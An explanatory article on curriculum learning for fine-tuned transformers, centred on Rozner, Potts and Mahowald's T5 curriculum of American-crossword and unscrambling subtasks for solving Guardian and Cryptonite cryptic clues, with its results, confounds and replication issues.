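# Training on Easier Subtasks Before a Hard Reasoning Task: Curriculum Learning for Fine-Tuned Transformers and Large Language Models

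## What does it mean to train a model on easier subtasks first?

Curriculum learning means training a machine-learning model on examples in a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) named the practice in *Curriculum Learning*, though the idea is older. In one version, the model first trains on different, simpler tasks that each exercise part of the final hard task, called the target task. For example, a model might practise unscrambling words before training on cryptic crossword clues. A component skill is an ability that the target task combines with others and that a model can practise separately.

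Most of the models are pretrained transformers. A transformer is a neural network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and builds a representation of each token using the others around it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining sets these weights by training the network to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of ordinary text, which needs no human labels. A large language model is a big transformer pretrained in this way. Fine-tuning, or post-training, starts from the pretrained weights instead of random ones, so the model already has a good deal of vocabulary, grammar and general knowledge. The early curriculum experiments used networks that started from random weights, which is one reason their results may not apply to pretrained models.

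Researchers use two main methods for the further training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model problems with answers or worked solutions and trains it to make that text more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL), the model writes its own solution and an automatic check determines whether it receives a reward. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the full name, the reward is a fixed amount if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. A common RL method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes it as sampling a group of answers to each question and computing a baseline from their scores, so it needs no second network to estimate how good an answer is. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

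An easy example therefore gives the model text to imitate under SFT, whereas under RL it provides only a problem that the model has to solve itself.

### Subtasks and difficulty levels

Rozner, Potts and Mahowald (2021), in *Decrypting Cryptic Crosswords*, give this example of an anagram clue: "Confused, Bret makes a language model (4)". The answer is BERT, an early transformer. "Confused" signals an anagram, "Bret" supplies the letters, "a language model" defines the answer, and the number gives its length. A solver must work out where the wordplay ends and the definition begins, rearrange the letters, and find a result that fits the definition.

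A subtask curriculum teaches parts of this separately. The model might first learn to turn "etalp" into PETAL, or to answer "flower part" with PETAL, and only then train on real cryptic clues. Rozner and colleagues did roughly this with T5, a transformer from Google, and kept showing it batches of the earlier tasks while it trained on the clues. This repetition, called replay, is meant to keep the model from forgetting the earlier tasks as it learns something new.

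A difficulty curriculum keeps the task the same and orders its instances from easy to hard. A model learning to solve cryptic anagram clues, for example, trains on such clues from the start, with short ones before long ones. Clue length is a poor measure of difficulty, though, since a four-word clue can be very hard. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) uses a difficulty function, which assigns each problem a whole number based on the structure of the reasoning rather than the length of the text. For one set of arithmetic word problems, this is the number of inference steps. For logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, it is the total number of knights and knaves. Training then runs in phases, each using only certain difficulty levels.

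Both practices are called curriculum learning, but the formal definition in Bengio and colleagues fits only one of them. Let P(z) be the probability of example z in the target task. At stage λ, which runs from 0 to 1, the model trains on a distribution Qλ(z) ∝ Wλ(z) P(z), where the weight Wλ(z) lies between 0 and 1. The sequence counts as a curriculum if the entropy of Qλ (roughly, the variety of the examples) keeps rising and no example's weight ever falls. At λ = 1 every weight is 1, and the model trains on the target task itself. A bare "etalp" never appears as a cryptic clue, so its P(z) is zero and no weight can add it to the training distribution. A subtask curriculum therefore doesn't meet the definition. It is closer to transfer learning, which uses one task to prepare for another. Bengio and colleagues consider curriculum learning a special form of transfer learning.

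Many difficulty curricula also violate the definition. In the easy-to-hard schedule that Mordig and colleagues mainly report, each phase covers a single level, so the weights on the easy problems drop to zero during training. In practice, people use "curriculum" for almost any planned sequence that ends at or near the target task.

### What a curriculum changes

A curriculum imposes an order on training, but it may also add data and change the mixture, which is the share of training that each task or difficulty level receives. The "etalp" and "flower part" drills, for example, are added data because a model trained without the curriculum never sees them. Any or all of these changes could explain why a model trained with a curriculum scores higher than one trained without it. Mixed training keeps the added data and the mixture but shuffles all the examples together to remove the order. Hard-only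 training uses the target task alone.

A difficulty curriculum changes only the order of training examples if it uses the same pool of problems as ordinary random sampling and the same overall share of each difficulty level. A subtask curriculum always adds data compared with hard-only training, because its subtask examples come from outside the target task.

A model trained on subtasks first may also improve simply because it trained for longer. Training budget here means the number of weight updates, with a fixed number of examples per update. Adding a subtask stage before ordinary fine-tuning increases this budget unless the experimenter removes updates elsewhere.

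| Curriculum compared with | What the difference reflects, equal budget | What it reflects, unequal budget |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-only training | Added data, mixture and order together | All of these, plus the amount of training |
| Mixed training, same examples in the same proportions | Order alone | Order plus the amount of training |
| The same stages in reverse | Direction: easy first or hard first | Direction plus the amount of training |

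For someone who only wants a better crossword solver, comparing easy-first training with hard-only training on an equal budget may be enough. It shows whether time on drills helps more than the same time on clues, but it doesn't show why. Comparing easy-first training with the reverse order has a different weakness. A model that finishes on easy examples may have partly forgotten the hard ones by the time of the test, so the easy-first model can score higher merely because it finished on the target task.

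Mixed training is the better control for testing whether order matters. Mordig and colleagues ran that comparison on large language models with equal budgets and found no consistent advantage for any order.

Bengio and colleagues proposed that a curriculum has two separate benefits, faster learning and a better final result. If the training budget runs out while the models trained with and without a curriculum are both still improving, a curriculum that only speeds up learning will also appear to improve the final result.

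### Early experiments

In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in an artificial, English-like language. The network processes one word at a time and feeds its own previous state back in as memory. Sentences ranged from "cats chase dogs" to nested ones such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". When trained on the whole language at once, the network failed even on its training sentences, and it failed again when Elman varied the architecture and settings. Elman then split the training into five phases of 10,000 sentences. The first phase had only simple sentences, and the share of complex ones rose by 25 percentage points in each later phase, reaching 100% in the fifth. Trained this way, the network learned the language and also handled new sentences. Training on the full language throughout also worked when Elman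 erased the network's memory after every third or fourth word early in training, and less often later.

Elman called this "the importance of starting small", but noted that networks need the whole data set from the start on some other problems. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to replicate the finding with similar networks and got the opposite result. They tested six versions of the grammar, with twenty runs for each version and training regime. Starting with simple sentences did not beat starting with the full language on any of the six versions, and it did worse overall. Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, added that simplified input hindered learning more as the artificial language became more like English.

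These papers do not fully explain why the two disagree. Rohde and Plaut used quite different settings, including a much lower learning rate (the size of each weight update) and far larger random starting weights. Elman's network may plausibly have failed on the full language because of its settings, in which case the curriculum made up for a badly configured baseline. According to Rohde and Plaut, Elman's full training set also contained 75 percent complex sentences, whereas the five phases of the curriculum average 50 percent.

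Bengio and colleagues took more care over both points. In one experiment, a network with three hidden layers classified small grey images as rectangles, ellipses or triangles. The easy set contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. They chose the network's settings to suit the baseline, which trained only on the more varied shapes, and reused them for the curriculum. The curriculum worked best when it switched to the varied shapes after 128 passes, half the maximum of 256. Since the curriculum network had seen more distinct images than the baseline, they also trained a network on both sets shuffled together. It did significantly worse than the best curriculum, and about as well as one that switched after only 16 passes, so the order seemed to matter here beyond the effect of the extra images. In a second experiment, on next-word prediction from Wikipedia with a vocabulary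 that grew from 5,000 words to 20,000, the curriculum's advantage was statistically significant but slight. The average log rank of the correct word was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it, where lower is better.

A plain easy-to-hard order can also do harm. Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network with a more durable memory, to read short Python programs character by character and output the result. They controlled difficulty through the number of digits in the integers and the depth to which operations nested, and compared four ways of choosing training programs:

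- hard-only training at the target difficulty;
- a "naive" curriculum, which raised the difficulty a step whenever progress stopped;
- a mixed strategy, which drew a random length and nesting depth for every program;
- a combined strategy, which took some programs from the naive curriculum and some from the mixed strategy.

The naive curriculum sometimes did worse than training only on hard examples. The combined strategy always beat the naive one and usually beat the mixed one. The combined strategy reached 99 percent accuracy on adding two nine-digit numbers, but the test supplied the correct earlier digits as the network produced each new one, which is easier than producing the whole sum unaided.

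Zaremba and Sutskever suggest that training only on five-digit sums encourages a network to spread the digits over its entire memory. To handle six-digit sums, it must then compress and rearrange what it stores, which may be hard to do through small adjustments. Including a few hard examples from the beginning would keep the network from learning to use its memory so wastefully. They did not test this explanation directly, and it concerns the fixed-size memory of a recurrent network, so it may not apply to transformers.

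With pretrained language models, the question shifted from how to order examples to which tasks to train on first. *Sentence Encoders on STILTs* (Phang, Févry and Bowman, 2018) added a stage of supervised training between pretraining and the target task. The paper chose intermediate tasks that had plenty of labelled data and did not claim that they were easier. One target task was RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples and asks whether one sentence follows from another. The intermediate task that helped most was MNLI, which poses the same kind of question with 393,000 examples and raised BERT's accuracy on RTE from 70.0 to 83.4 percent. An intermediate stage of detecting sentences with swapped words instead lowered it to 59.6 percent.

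Phang and colleagues also ran a small experiment to separate the effect of the extra data from the effect of its order, using GPT, an early OpenAI language model. The model reached 54.2 percent when trained on RTE alone, 70.4 when trained on MNLI and then RTE, and 68.6 when trained on the two shuffled together. Shuffling and then finishing on RTE gave 67.5. Shuffled training therefore achieved 14.4 of the 16.2 points that staged training gained over RTE alone. The remaining 1.8 points are doubtful, because the paper's appendix gives 57.8 percent for what appears to be the same RTE-only baseline, a difference of 3.6 points. The experiment also covers only one pair of tasks, which Phang and colleagues chose because its improvement was among the largest.

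Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Muppet*, scaled the intermediate stage up to about 50 data sets and 4.8 million labelled examples, and called it pre-finetuning. The model trained on all the tasks at once, in mixed batches, so the only order was that this stage came before the target task. Pre-finetuning could make a model worse when there were few tasks, but above roughly 15, performance improved steadily as they added more. The smaller version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, improved from 78.7 to 87.8 percent on RTE, although RTE was itself among the pre-finetuning data sets. In the view of Aghajanyan and colleagues, using many intermediate tasks removes the need to guess which ones will help. Rozner and colleagues, in the same year, instead gave T5 only a few tasks, all closely related to solving a cryptic clue.

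## How was the T5 crossword curriculum built?

Rozner, Potts and Mahowald chose their subtasks based on what a solver does with a cryptic clue.

### The parts of a cryptic clue

A cryptic clue reads like an ordinary phrase but has two separate parts: a definition of the answer, as in a standard crossword, and wordplay that gives a second way to reach the same answer. The National Puzzlers' League guide *Solving Cryptic Crosswords* also calls the wordplay the "subsidiary indication". The definition always comes at the beginning or end of the clue, but nothing marks the boundary between the two parts.

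Rozner and colleagues use the clue "But everything's really trivial, initially, for a transformer model (4)" as their main example. The definition is "a transformer model". The word "initially" is an indicator, a word that signals which operation to perform. Here, it signals taking the first letters of the words before it, "But everything's really trivial", which gives B, E, R and T. A solver can be confident that the answer is BERT because it fits both the definition and the wordplay and has four letters, as the clue requires.

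Taking initials is one of roughly 15 major clue types. In "Language model in somber text (4)", BERT is hidden across the last two words, and "in" is the indicator. "Model Sesame Street character (4)" puts two definitions side by side and has no indicator. In "A language model exist? Right time! (4)", the solver replaces "exist" with BE and abbreviates "right" and "time" to R and T. Other clues depend on sound, such as those where "high ring" stands for "hiring".

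Many clues combine several operations. The Guardian setter Rufus clued ADOPTS as "Assumes toads move around quietly". "Assumes" is the definition. "Move" is an instruction to rearrange the letters of "toads", "quietly" stands for P (from *piano* in musical scores), and "around" means that the rearranged letters surround the P. A solver needs a synonym, an abbreviation, an anagram and an insertion, and has to work out that the clue requires them. Sadallah, Kotova and Kochmar (2024), who later tried large language models on cryptic clues, describe the puzzles as relying on general knowledge and on manipulating language at different levels.

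Rozner and colleagues ran a solver by Deits as a baseline. Its hand-written rules handle anagrams, initials, hidden words, insertions and reversals, but not double definitions or clues like the BE + R + T one. It also generally fails when the definition is longer than one word.

A neural network could instead learn the clue types from examples, but a clue paired with its answer doesn't show which words are the definition, which word is the indicator, or what happened to the letters. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model has to learn all of this at once from the answers alone. Spelling is also hard for T5 because it receives tokens, not individual letters. Rozner and colleagues thought that T5's pretraining would help with each element separately and that the hard part was learning to combine them.

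### The Guardian clues and the three splits

The target task consists of 142,380 cryptic clues from 5,518 puzzles that the Guardian published between July 1999 and October 2020. They have 55,783 distinct answers, or about 2.55 clues per answer. For 97.4 percent of the clues, the answer is one or two words long. The model receives a clue and its letter count, but not the grid, and has to produce the answer. A cryptic clue generally has only one answer that fits, so solvers depend less on crossing letters than they do with American crosswords, where lacking the grid would be a serious handicap.

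Because answers recur, a model's score depends heavily on how the clues are divided between training and testing. Rozner and colleagues made three splits, each with a training set, a development set for choosing between versions of a model, and a test set. The public dataset they posted in November 2021 has a separate file for each split.

| Split | Clues that must stay together | Training | Development | Test |
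|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 85,428 | 28,476 | 28,476 |
| Disjoint | All clues with the same answer | 85,149 | 28,710 | 28,521 |
| Word-initial disjoint | All clues whose answers share their first two letters | 75,847 | 32,628 | 33,905 |

On the random split, the same answer can appear in both training and testing with different clues. A model may then score points by remembering which words tend to go with which answers, without working out any wordplay. A simple nearest-neighbour method finds the training clues that share the most words with the test clue and returns one of their answers. It solved 6.1 percent of the test clues on the random split. Because it can only return answers from the training set, it scores zero on the disjoint split and any other split that keeps training and test answers separate.

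The disjoint split still treats ABDICATE and ABDICATES as different answers, so one can be in the training set and the other in the test set. Rozner and colleagues noticed that T5 handled such changes of ending well, so it could benefit from having seen a word closely related to the test answer. They therefore made the word-initial disjoint split, which puts all answers that start with the same two letters, such as ABDICATE, ABDICATES and ABACUS, in the same set. This keeps most inflections together, though related words that start differently, such as ABLE and UNABLE, can still be separated. It also leaves a smaller training set, as the table shows.

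Both disjoint splits apply only to the cryptic clues. The subtasks used the same American crossword clues for every split, and Rozner and colleagues did not remove answers that also appear in the cryptic test set. If PETAL is a test answer on the strictest split, the model has seen no cryptic clue for PETAL in training, but it may have unscrambled the word many times.

### Scoring an answer

T5 produces its candidates by beam search, which builds several answers at once, token by token, and keeps the most probable ones at each step. Rozner and colleagues generated 100 candidates per clue for the main results, but only five when comparing curricula, which is faster.

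They then discarded every candidate of the wrong length. The main score is the percentage of clues for which the highest-ranked remaining candidate is correct. A second score is the percentage for which the correct answer is among the top ten remaining candidates.

The length filter is justified because a human solver can't write a six-letter word into five squares, but it also raises the top-ten score of ordinary fine-tuned T5 by roughly 6 percent. The input already includes the letter count, but T5 doesn't always produce answers of that length. The reported accuracy is therefore that of T5 combined with a length check. The top-ten score is meant to reflect how people solve a whole puzzle, using letters from crossing answers to narrow down a short list of candidates.

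### The four subtasks

Three of the four subtasks come from a public collection of American crossword clues, most of which are fairly direct definitions or synonyms, without the wordplay of cryptic clues. Cleaning removed fill-in-the-blank clues, clues that refer to another entry in the grid, and clues ending in a question mark, which in American puzzles usually signals a pun. This left about 2.5 million pairs of clues and answers, more than 17 times the size of the Guardian set. The pairs cover 250,000 distinct answers, with an average of around ten clues each, and are close to a very large reverse dictionary that goes from definitions to words. The fourth subtask uses an ordinary English dictionary.

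The table shows an example input for each task when the answer is PETAL. ACW stands for American Crossword. The label before the colon helps the model tell the tasks apart.

| Task | Input | Skill it exercises |
|---|---|---|
| ACW | phrase: flower part (5) | Finding a word from its definition |
| ACW-descramble | descramble: etalp flower part (5) | Using a definition and jumbled letters together |
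| ACW-descramble-word | descramble word: etalp (5) | Rearranging letters |
| Anagrams | anagram: confusingly plate (5) | Following an indicator and rearranging a real word |

Training on ACW teaches the model only definition lookup. A typical answer has about ten clues, so the model trains on several descriptions of the same word. This is useful practice for cryptic clues, which often define the answer in an unusual way.

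ACW-descramble is the closest of the four to a cryptic clue because it gives two independent routes to the answer. The scrambled letters go at the beginning or end of the clue at random, so "flower part etalp (5)" is just as likely as the version in the table, and the model can't rely on position to find the definition. The training program also reshuffled the letters each time it used a clue, so memorising that "etalp" stands for PETAL would have been little use.

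ACW-descramble is still much easier than a real anagram clue. "Etalp" is plainly not a word, so the solver can easily see which part needs unscrambling. In the Guardian clue for ADOPTS, "toads" looks like a natural part of the sentence, and the solver has to suspect it. ACW-descramble also has no indicator, so it can't teach the model that "confused" or "move" might be an instruction.

ACW-descramble-word removes the definition, leaving only the scrambled letters. Rozner and colleagues included it mainly for comparison with ACW-descramble, which also involves unscrambling but resembles a complete clue. If ACW-descramble helped more, its resemblance to the target task would be the likelier reason, whereas equal gains would mean that practice with letters was probably what mattered.

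The anagram task does include indicators. The program took a group of dictionary words that share the same letters, picked one as the input and another as the answer, and added a randomly chosen indicator such as "mixed up", "drunk" or "confusingly" before or after the input. Using a real word such as "plate" as the input is closer to genuine anagram wordplay than using a nonword such as "etalp". But the task often has no single right answer, because it lacks the definition that a cryptic clue would include. "Plate" can become "pleat" or "leapt", for example, and the model is marked right only if it produces the one the program picked.

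None of the subtasks covers initials, hidden words, soundalikes or insertions. Any improvement the curriculum brings on those clue types must therefore be indirect, for instance through better definition lookup or better knowledge of spelling.

Rozner and colleagues tried six curricula made from these tasks:

- ACW alone;
- ACW-descramble alone;
- ACW with ACW-descramble;
- ACW with ACW-descramble-word;
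- ACW with anagrams;
- ACW with ACW-descramble and anagrams.

Bare unscrambling and anagrams appear only alongside ACW, so these runs can't show what either would do as the sole preparation for cryptic clues.

### The training schedule

All six curricula used T5-base, a version of T5 with about 220 million weights, and supervised fine-tuning throughout. The procedure has five steps:

1. Start from the pretrained T5-base weights.
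2. Train on the subtasks alone. An epoch is one full pass through a dataset. A curriculum with one subtask ran for four epochs, and one with two subtasks ran for two epochs of each, so that the total amount of subtask training was about the same.
3. Reset the optimizer and keep the weights. The optimizer is the algorithm that calculates each weight update, and it keeps running statistics from earlier updates. The one used here also takes smaller steps as training goes on, so without a reset the cryptic clues would have started with the small steps left over from a long first phase.
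4. Train on the cryptic clues, with replay. For every 20 batches of cryptic clues, the model also received six batches of subtask examples. With one subtask the ratio was 20:6, and with two it was 20:3:3.
5. Check the model on the development clues after each epoch, and keep the version that gets the most top-ranked answers right.

The curriculum with three subtasks used a ratio of 20:3:3:1, with one batch for anagrams. It therefore replayed seven batches for every 20, while the others replayed six. For their final model, Rozner and colleagues used the most accurate pair, ACW with ACW-descramble, and lengthened the first phase from two epochs to four.

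The schedule was tuned by hand. The method gives no reason to prefer six replay batches to three or ten, or four epochs of preparation to some other number, and a systematic search might have found a better combination.

The first phase is much longer than the second because its datasets are much larger. Two epochs each of ACW and ACW-descramble come to about 10 million examples. The second phase ran for up to 15 epochs, which on the random split is about 1.3 million cryptic clue examples, plus nearly 0.4 million replayed subtask examples. Cryptic clues therefore make up about a ninth of all the training examples, and an even smaller share for the final model. Replayed examples make up about 4 percent of all the subtask examples.

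Training with the curriculum took about 12 hours on one GPU. The baseline, the same T5-base model fine-tuned only on cryptic clues, took under two hours. It received no extra training to make up the difference, so the comparison does not control for training time.

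## How much did the curriculum gain on crosswords, and what caused the gain?

In Rozner and colleagues' experiments on the random split of the Guardian clues, T5-base solved 16.3 percent of the test clues after ordinary fine-tuning and 21.8 percent after the curriculum. On the word-initial disjoint split, where no test answer shares its first two letters with a training answer, the scores were 1.1 and 6.5 percent.

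| Model | Random split, top | Random split, top ten | Word-initial disjoint, top | Word-initial disjoint, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet lookup | 2.6 | 10.7 | 2.6 | 10.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 6.1 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rule-based solver | 7.3 | 14.7 | 7.3 | 14.5 |
| T5-base, cryptic clues only | 16.3 | 33.9 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| T5-base with curriculum | 21.8 | 42.4 | 6.5 | 20.0 |

All figures are percentages of test clues, counted after the length filter.

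The WordNet baseline looks up the first and last words of a clue in WordNet, a database of English word meanings, because the definition is always at the start or end of the clue. It proposes synonyms, broader terms and narrower terms for those words, and ranks them by how many letters they share with the rest of the clue. It scores 2.6 percent, roughly what one-word definition lookup can achieve with almost no help from the wordplay.

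The gain on the random split is 5.5 percentage points, or about 1,570 more clues solved out of 28,476. With that many clues, the standard error of each score is about a quarter of a point. Variation between training runs could be larger, but Rozner and colleagues report only one score per model and no measure of spread. They chose the curriculum by its score on the development clues, but this doesn't seem to have inflated the result, since the final model solved 21.5 percent of those clues and 21.8 percent of the test clues.

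On the stricter split, the gain is almost the same size, 5.4 points, but the baseline is so low that the score rises sixfold. T5 with the curriculum still solved fewer of these clues than Deits's hand-written rules, but it beat the rules on the top-ten score, 20.0 to 14.5 percent.

### The same curriculum on Times and Telegraph clues

Efrat and colleagues released a similar dataset, Cryptonite, in 2021. *What Makes Cryptic Crosswords Challenging for LLMs?* (2024) reports that it has 523,114 clues from The Times and The Telegraph, and that T5 scored 7.6 percent on it. Rozner and colleagues tried their best pair of subtasks on Cryptonite, this time with T5-large, a bigger version of the model. The subtasks were American crossword clues (ACW) and the same clues with the scrambled answer attached (ACW-descramble).

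| Cryptonite split | T5-large, cryptic clues only | T5-large with curriculum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.2 | 52.1 | −1.1 |
| Disjoint | 10.9 | 19.9 | +9.0 |
| Word-initial disjoint | 4.9 | 12.8 | +7.9 |

On the disjoint split, the curriculum raised T5-large's score by 9.0 points, from 10.9 percent to 19.9 percent. The final score is 12.3 points above the 7.6 percent published for an earlier T5-large, but 3.3 of those points don't come from the curriculum, because Rozner and colleagues' model scored 10.9 percent before they added any subtasks.

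These runs show that the benefit isn't limited to the Guardian's setters or to the smaller model. They also suggest that it doesn't come from handling definitions and letters better, since that should have helped on the random split too, where the curriculum gained nothing. Half a million cryptic clues don't seem to teach those skills well enough on their own to explain the missing gain, because the disjoint split draws on the same pool of clues and the model without a curriculum scored only 10.9 percent there.

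The two splits differ in whether the cryptic training set contains the test answers. The curriculum helped T5-large a great deal when those answers were missing and not at all when many of them were present. This suggests that the subtasks partly substituted for the missing answers.

Part of the 5.5-point gain on the Guardian random split could have the same source as the gains on Cryptonite. The Guardian set has so few clues per answer that some test answers will be absent from the training set even when the split is random.

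### Which subtasks helped

Rozner and colleagues compared their curricula on the development clues of the random split. The scores below are slightly lower than those in the main results, partly because T5 generated only five candidates per clue.

| Subtasks | Top answer correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.7 |
| ACW | 18.3 |
| ACW-descramble | 13.1 |
| ACW and ACW-descramble-word | 17.8 |
| ACW and ACW-descramble | 20.2 |

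American clues alone added 2.6 points, and ACW-descramble alone took away 2.6 points. Together they added 4.5 points, even though their separate effects sum to zero.

A second column of results covers only anagram clues. A program found these by removing the spaces and punctuation from each clue and looking for an unbroken run of letters that rearranges into the answer. On this subset, ACW-descramble alone did better than no curriculum. The drill improved accuracy on the clue type it was modelled on, but accuracy over all the clues fell.

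Rozner and colleagues did not test why T5 did worse on the other clues, but the drill itself may explain it. Every ACW-descramble input contains all the letters of the answer, so over roughly ten million examples T5 can learn to find the answer mainly from the letters and make little use of the definition. That would hurt its performance on cryptic clues, because nearly all of them have a definition and most do not contain the answer's letters in one place. Plain American clues do not supply the answer's letters, so mixing them in would keep training T5 to use definitions.

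The most informative comparison is between ACW-descramble and ACW-descramble-word, each paired with ACW, because the two tasks differ only in whether the scrambled letters come with a definition. Accuracy was 20.2 percent with the definition and 17.8 percent without it, half a point below training on ACW alone. Practice with letters improved overall accuracy only when T5 also had to combine the letters with a definition.

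The better run contained twice as many definitions, but this probably doesn't explain the difference. The ACW run contained just as many as the better run, with no scrambled letters to interfere, and scored only 18.3 percent.

Resemblance to the target task alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a subtask will help. ACW-descramble resembles a cryptic clue more than ACW does, but it was much less effective on its own. The closer resemblance helped only when another subtask covered definition lookup, which most of the target clues require. More realistic wordplay didn't help either. The dictionary anagrams use real words and indicators, as cryptic clues do, but neither of the two curricula that included them beat ACW with ACW-descramble.

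### Data, training time and order

The curriculum's ten extra hours of training probably don't explain the whole gain. The ACW-descramble run had as large a training budget as the other curricula and still finished below the baseline, so the kind of extra training matters too.

More passes over the cryptic clues might not have helped the baseline much either, since Rozner and colleagues trained it for up to 15 epochs and kept the best version. This is an inference, because they did not train the baseline for longer to check.

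Comparing the curricula with one another gives a firmer result because they use the same number of examples. Replacing half of the ACW examples with ACW-descramble raised accuracy from 18.3 to 20.2 percent, with the same source of clues and set of answers. Apart from any luck in a single training run, this 1.9-point gain must come from the content of the drills. The other 2.6 points, from 15.7 to 18.3, could come from practice with definitions, longer training, exposure to more possible answers, or some mix of these.

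None of these comparisons tests whether the order of training mattered, because every curriculum put the subtasks first and no run shuffled the same examples together from the start. A proper control would have trained T5 on about eight subtask examples for every cryptic clue throughout. A model trained that way might well have come close to the staged model's performance, as shuffled training did in Phang and colleagues' experiment on sentence pairs.

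There was no run without replay either. The first phase and the replayed batches could each have produced the improvement, and the published scores don't separate their effects. The released code would have made a partial test easy, since the length of the first phase is a single setting. All the curricula set it to at least two epochs. If it were set to zero, T5 would train on the cryptic clues from the start, with replay batches mixed in. That run would use far fewer subtask examples than the real curriculum, so it couldn't replace the mixed-training control, but it would show how much replay achieves alone.

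The experiment supports a more modest claim: adding a suitable pair of subtasks makes T5 better at cryptic clues than training on the clues alone. That may be enough for someone who only wants a better solver and has ten more hours of GPU time.

### Had T5 already seen the answers?

Rozner and colleagues did not apply the disjoint splits to the American clues, whose answers are so numerous that they probably include a large share of the Guardian's. T5 may therefore have practised many of the test answers during the subtasks.

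This matters most on the word-initial disjoint split, where ordinary T5 fell to 1.1 percent. The rule-based solver got 7.3 percent on both splits, so the test clues themselves are no harder there. T5 failed because its training set left out the test answers and their close relatives.

There is probably another cause. In this split, every test answer begins with a letter pair that no training answer begins with. Fine-tuning makes the training answers more likely and leaves less probability for words with other openings, whatever the clue. A model could therefore answer many clues incorrectly even if it handled the definition and the wordplay tolerably well.

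A result from a much larger model fits this explanation. *Language Models are Crossword Solvers* (2024) reports that Mistral 7B scored 1.2 percent on the same split after supervised fine-tuning, and 4.6 percent with ten examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. The two methods differ in other ways, but if the training set had improved the model's general skill at cryptic clues, the fine-tuned model should not have scored so far below the original.

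The curriculum would counteract the problem because American crossword answers begin with all the common letter pairs. The first phase trains T5 to produce these answers, and replay keeps it producing them while it trains on the cryptic clues. Rozner and colleagues similarly remark that replay re-exposes T5 to outputs missing from the cryptic training set.

The top-ten scores also show that the curriculum mainly helped T5 propose the right word at all, rather than choose better among the same candidates. Without the curriculum, the correct answer was among T5's ten best candidates for only 5.8 percent of the clues on this split. With it, the figure was 20.0 percent. Even if the model without the curriculum had ranked its ten candidates perfectly, it would have scored below the 6.5 percent that the curriculum model got right with its first choice.

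Exposure to the answers could also help more directly, because the definition in a cryptic clue may closely match an American clue for the same answer. If T5 has learned that "flower part" leads to PETAL, it can solve a cryptic clue with that definition and ignore the wordplay. A nearest-neighbour baseline that searched the American clues would have shown how many test clues T5 could solve just by matching definitions.

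The sixfold improvement is poor evidence that T5 learned transferable wordplay. The disjoint splits are supposed to test whether T5 can work out answers it hasn't been trained to give, and the curriculum weakens that test by training T5 on some of those answers in American crosswords. This is hardly a flaw for practical purposes. Human solvers already know most of the answers as ordinary words, so a model that has never been trained on the word ABACUS is at an artificial disadvantage, and it is reasonable to use American crosswords to remove that disadvantage.

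The random split gives better evidence on this point. ACW alone and ACW with ACW-descramble exposed T5 to the same answers, so exposure can't explain the 1.9-point difference between them. Rozner and colleagues published no such comparison of subtasks for the stricter split, so their results don't show how much of the 5.4-point gain there would remain if the American data contained none of the test answers. One could find out by deleting every American answer that begins with one of the test set's letter pairs and training again. Rozner and colleagues did divide American answers by their first two letters, but for a separate experiment on unscrambling.

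### What T5 learned about letters

In that experiment, Rozner and colleagues fine-tuned T5 to unscramble words and tested it on words held out of training. T5 got 63.8 percent of the test words right when the training and test words were split at random, and 3.7 percent when no test word shared its first two letters with a training word.

The higher figure is impressive for a model that receives tokens instead of letters. To turn "etalp" into PETAL, the model needs some information about how the word is spelled, but it may never have received PETAL as individual letters. Rozner and colleagues conclude that T5 handles character-level tasks surprisingly well.

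The lower figure greatly limits what one can infer from this. Someone who knows how to unscramble words can unscramble those starting with AB as easily as those starting with PE. T5 apparently learned something narrower, closer to recognising which familiar output fits a jumble of letters. The suppressed openings described above may also partly explain the lower figure, since T5 could have had the right spelling information and still failed to produce a word with an unfamiliar beginning. Either way, the skill depended heavily on which words T5 had practised producing.

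If unscrambling practice transfers this poorly to words with new openings, ACW-descramble probably helped on the word-initial disjoint split largely because its training examples included the test answers. Deleting those answers from the American data might remove much of the benefit for anagrams as well as for definitions.

Rozner and colleagues also tested whether T5 uses the wordplay when it solves real clues. They took anagram clues in which the letters to rearrange spell a name and replaced that name with another, leaving the definition unchanged. In their example clue, "Confused, Bret makes a language model (4)", "Bret" could become "John". The letters would no longer give BERT, but "a language model" would still describe it. A solver who relies on the definition will still answer BERT, which a solver who checks the wordplay should reject.

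Rozner and colleagues describe T5's behaviour as "partially consistent with human solving strategies". The letters influenced T5's answers, which rules out the explanation that it treats a cryptic clue as a plain definition surrounded by noise. But the test covers only anagrams in which a name supplies the letters, so it doesn't show how T5 handles hidden words, soundalikes or insertions.

The results of the two tests are compatible because T5 can use the letters in a clue to favour one known word over another without having a general procedure for rearranging letters. A curriculum that taught it more words and gave it practice in checking them against both letters and a definition would raise its score in the way the subtask comparison shows.

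### Replication

Rozner and colleagues released code for the whole experiment, including the settings for each curriculum, so the missing controls would be fairly easy to run. However, someone repeating the work may not get identical training data. According to a comment in the code, when an American clue ended in a full stop, an early version of the cleaning step mistakenly removed the last letter of the answer instead of the full stop. It is unclear from the comment whether the published runs used that version.

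Later papers on cryptic clues have quoted the T5 scores instead of rerunning the training. *Language Models are Crossword Solvers* includes the curriculum's 6.5 percent in a table of earlier results. The table attributes ordinary T5's 1.1 percent to Efrat and colleagues, although Rozner and colleagues report the same score for their own baseline. The Cryptonite runs are therefore the closest to a replication, and they come from the same team as the original runs and use the same unfiltered American clues.

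*Are LLMs Good Cryptic Crossword Solvers?* (2024) also compares its models with the published T5 results. It cites the curriculum's improvement as a reason to try the method on large language models, but leaves this to future work.

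## What happened when large language models took on the same crosswords?

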